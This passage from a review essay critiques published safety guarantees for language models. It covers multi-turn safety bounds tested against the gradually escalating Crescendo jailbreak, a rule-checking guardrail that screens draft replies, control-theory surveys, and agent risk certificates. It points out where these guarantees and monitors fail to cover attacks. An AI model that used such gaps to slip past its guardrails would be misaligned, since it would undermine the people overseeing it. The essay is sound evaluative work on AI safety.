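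Their other proposal, called safety persistence, uses the probability β that a turn is safe and also keeps most of the conversation's distance from the unsafe region. They say β^k improves on the simple product for k turns if β is greater than the worst-case safety of one turn. But under the paper's own definitions, β can't be greater than the worst-case safety, because it requires a turn to keep its distance as well as be safe. The paper gives 0.79 for β and 0.78 for the worst case for Llama-2-7B, a difference that must come from estimation.

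The table compares the simple product and the paper's combined bound with the share of conversations that stayed safe under Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually:

| Model and number of turns | Simple product | Combined bound | Safe under Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 5 turns | 44% | 55% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, 10 turns | 20% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5 turns | 42% | 51% | 74% |
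| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10 turns | 18% | 28% | 58% |
| Llama-2-7B, 5 turns | 29% | 36% | 55% |
| Llama-2-7B, 20 turns | 1% | 2% | 22% |

These bounds are too low to justify using any of the models where safety matters. The formula for the combined bound multiplies the mode bound by extra factors of β, which can only lower it. Yet for Llama-2-7B over five turns, the paper reports 36% for the combined bound and 34% for modes alone. These figures can't both follow from the printed formulas and the same estimates.

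The formal guarantee covers only attackers who change at most five characters of a reference message. Crescendo uses entirely new messages, so the last column shows the models' results against one attack outside the guarantee. Liu and colleagues found their modes by clustering 500 safe conversations, and acknowledge that attacks may lead to regions those conversations never reached.

### Whole conversations or single replies?

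*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) argues for protecting whole interactions because, in teaching, therapy and care, harm often builds up through replies that each look acceptable. If someone hints that nobody would miss them, a filter would not block a friendly suggestion to get some rest, but that reply may leave the person without help. The paper proposes allowing a reply only if the conversation stays in a safe set however the user reacts.

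Ramnauth and colleagues also distinguish detecting a violation from preventing one. Prevention requires a rule that restricts what the system may do next. Their system, the Grounded Observer, checks each draft reply against a set of rules before the user sees it. If a reply to a frustrated user must score at least 0.50 for empathy, a draft that scores 0.47 passes with a tolerance of 0.05, but with a tolerance of 0.01 the model must write a new one. If new drafts keep failing, the system can send a prepared reply. They used versions of the system for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools.

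Ramnauth and colleagues argue convincingly for looking at whole conversations, but their safe set contains the states that are acceptable under a specification, and in some of these failure may already be unavoidable, as it is for the car 35 m from the wall. Keeping a conversation in such a set requires at least one allowed reply in every state. They discuss the case in which no reply is allowed and suggest looking further ahead as an extension. They say that their system gives no absolute formal guarantee, because it has to estimate the state of the conversation and because social norms are hard to turn into rules.

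The two surveys of control and language models are more optimistic. Nosrati and colleagues want language models to become "as trustworthy and robust as their electromechanical counterparts". They hope studying the stability and controllability of models built on state-space equations will ensure bounded and reliable outputs. However, boundedness only limits the size of numbers, and a model whose hidden states are ordinary in size can still write instructions for a crime.

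Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe alignment as either a safety problem or a problem of following a desired path, with the neural network as the plant. They count this work among recent and exploratory directions. Yet they write that the token filter ensures texts respect the safety constraints, without mentioning that this requires an accurate classifier and at least one token that passes. Both surveys also present training on human feedback as a control loop, but that loop changes the model's weights during training and doesn't limit what can happen in a particular conversation.

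Published criticism of these guarantees is scarce, and most of it concerns the statistics. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents, objects to treating an agent's runs as independent draws with the same odds, because identical instructions can lead to different plans. But draws with the same odds can still give different results, as rolls of a die do. For a fixed prompt and fixed settings, the draws in Nazeri and colleagues' experiments do have the same odds. The objection is stronger when a company updates the model or a tool starts to behave differently. Baheri and Wei's shield partly answers it, since their proof allows earlier results to influence which calls the agent makes later, but the proof still requires each tool's odds to stay the same whenever the listed facts are the same.

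*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) raises a similar concern about its own certificates, which put an upper limit on the probability that an agent completes a dangerous task within a given number of attempts. The certificates depend on assumptions that audits don't test, including some about how results carry over to new conditions. Changing these assumptions can substantially change the certified number of attempts, so the paper states them next to its results. In the example of 100 harmless answers, that would mean publishing the 3.6% with the prompt, model version, sampling settings and definition of harm.
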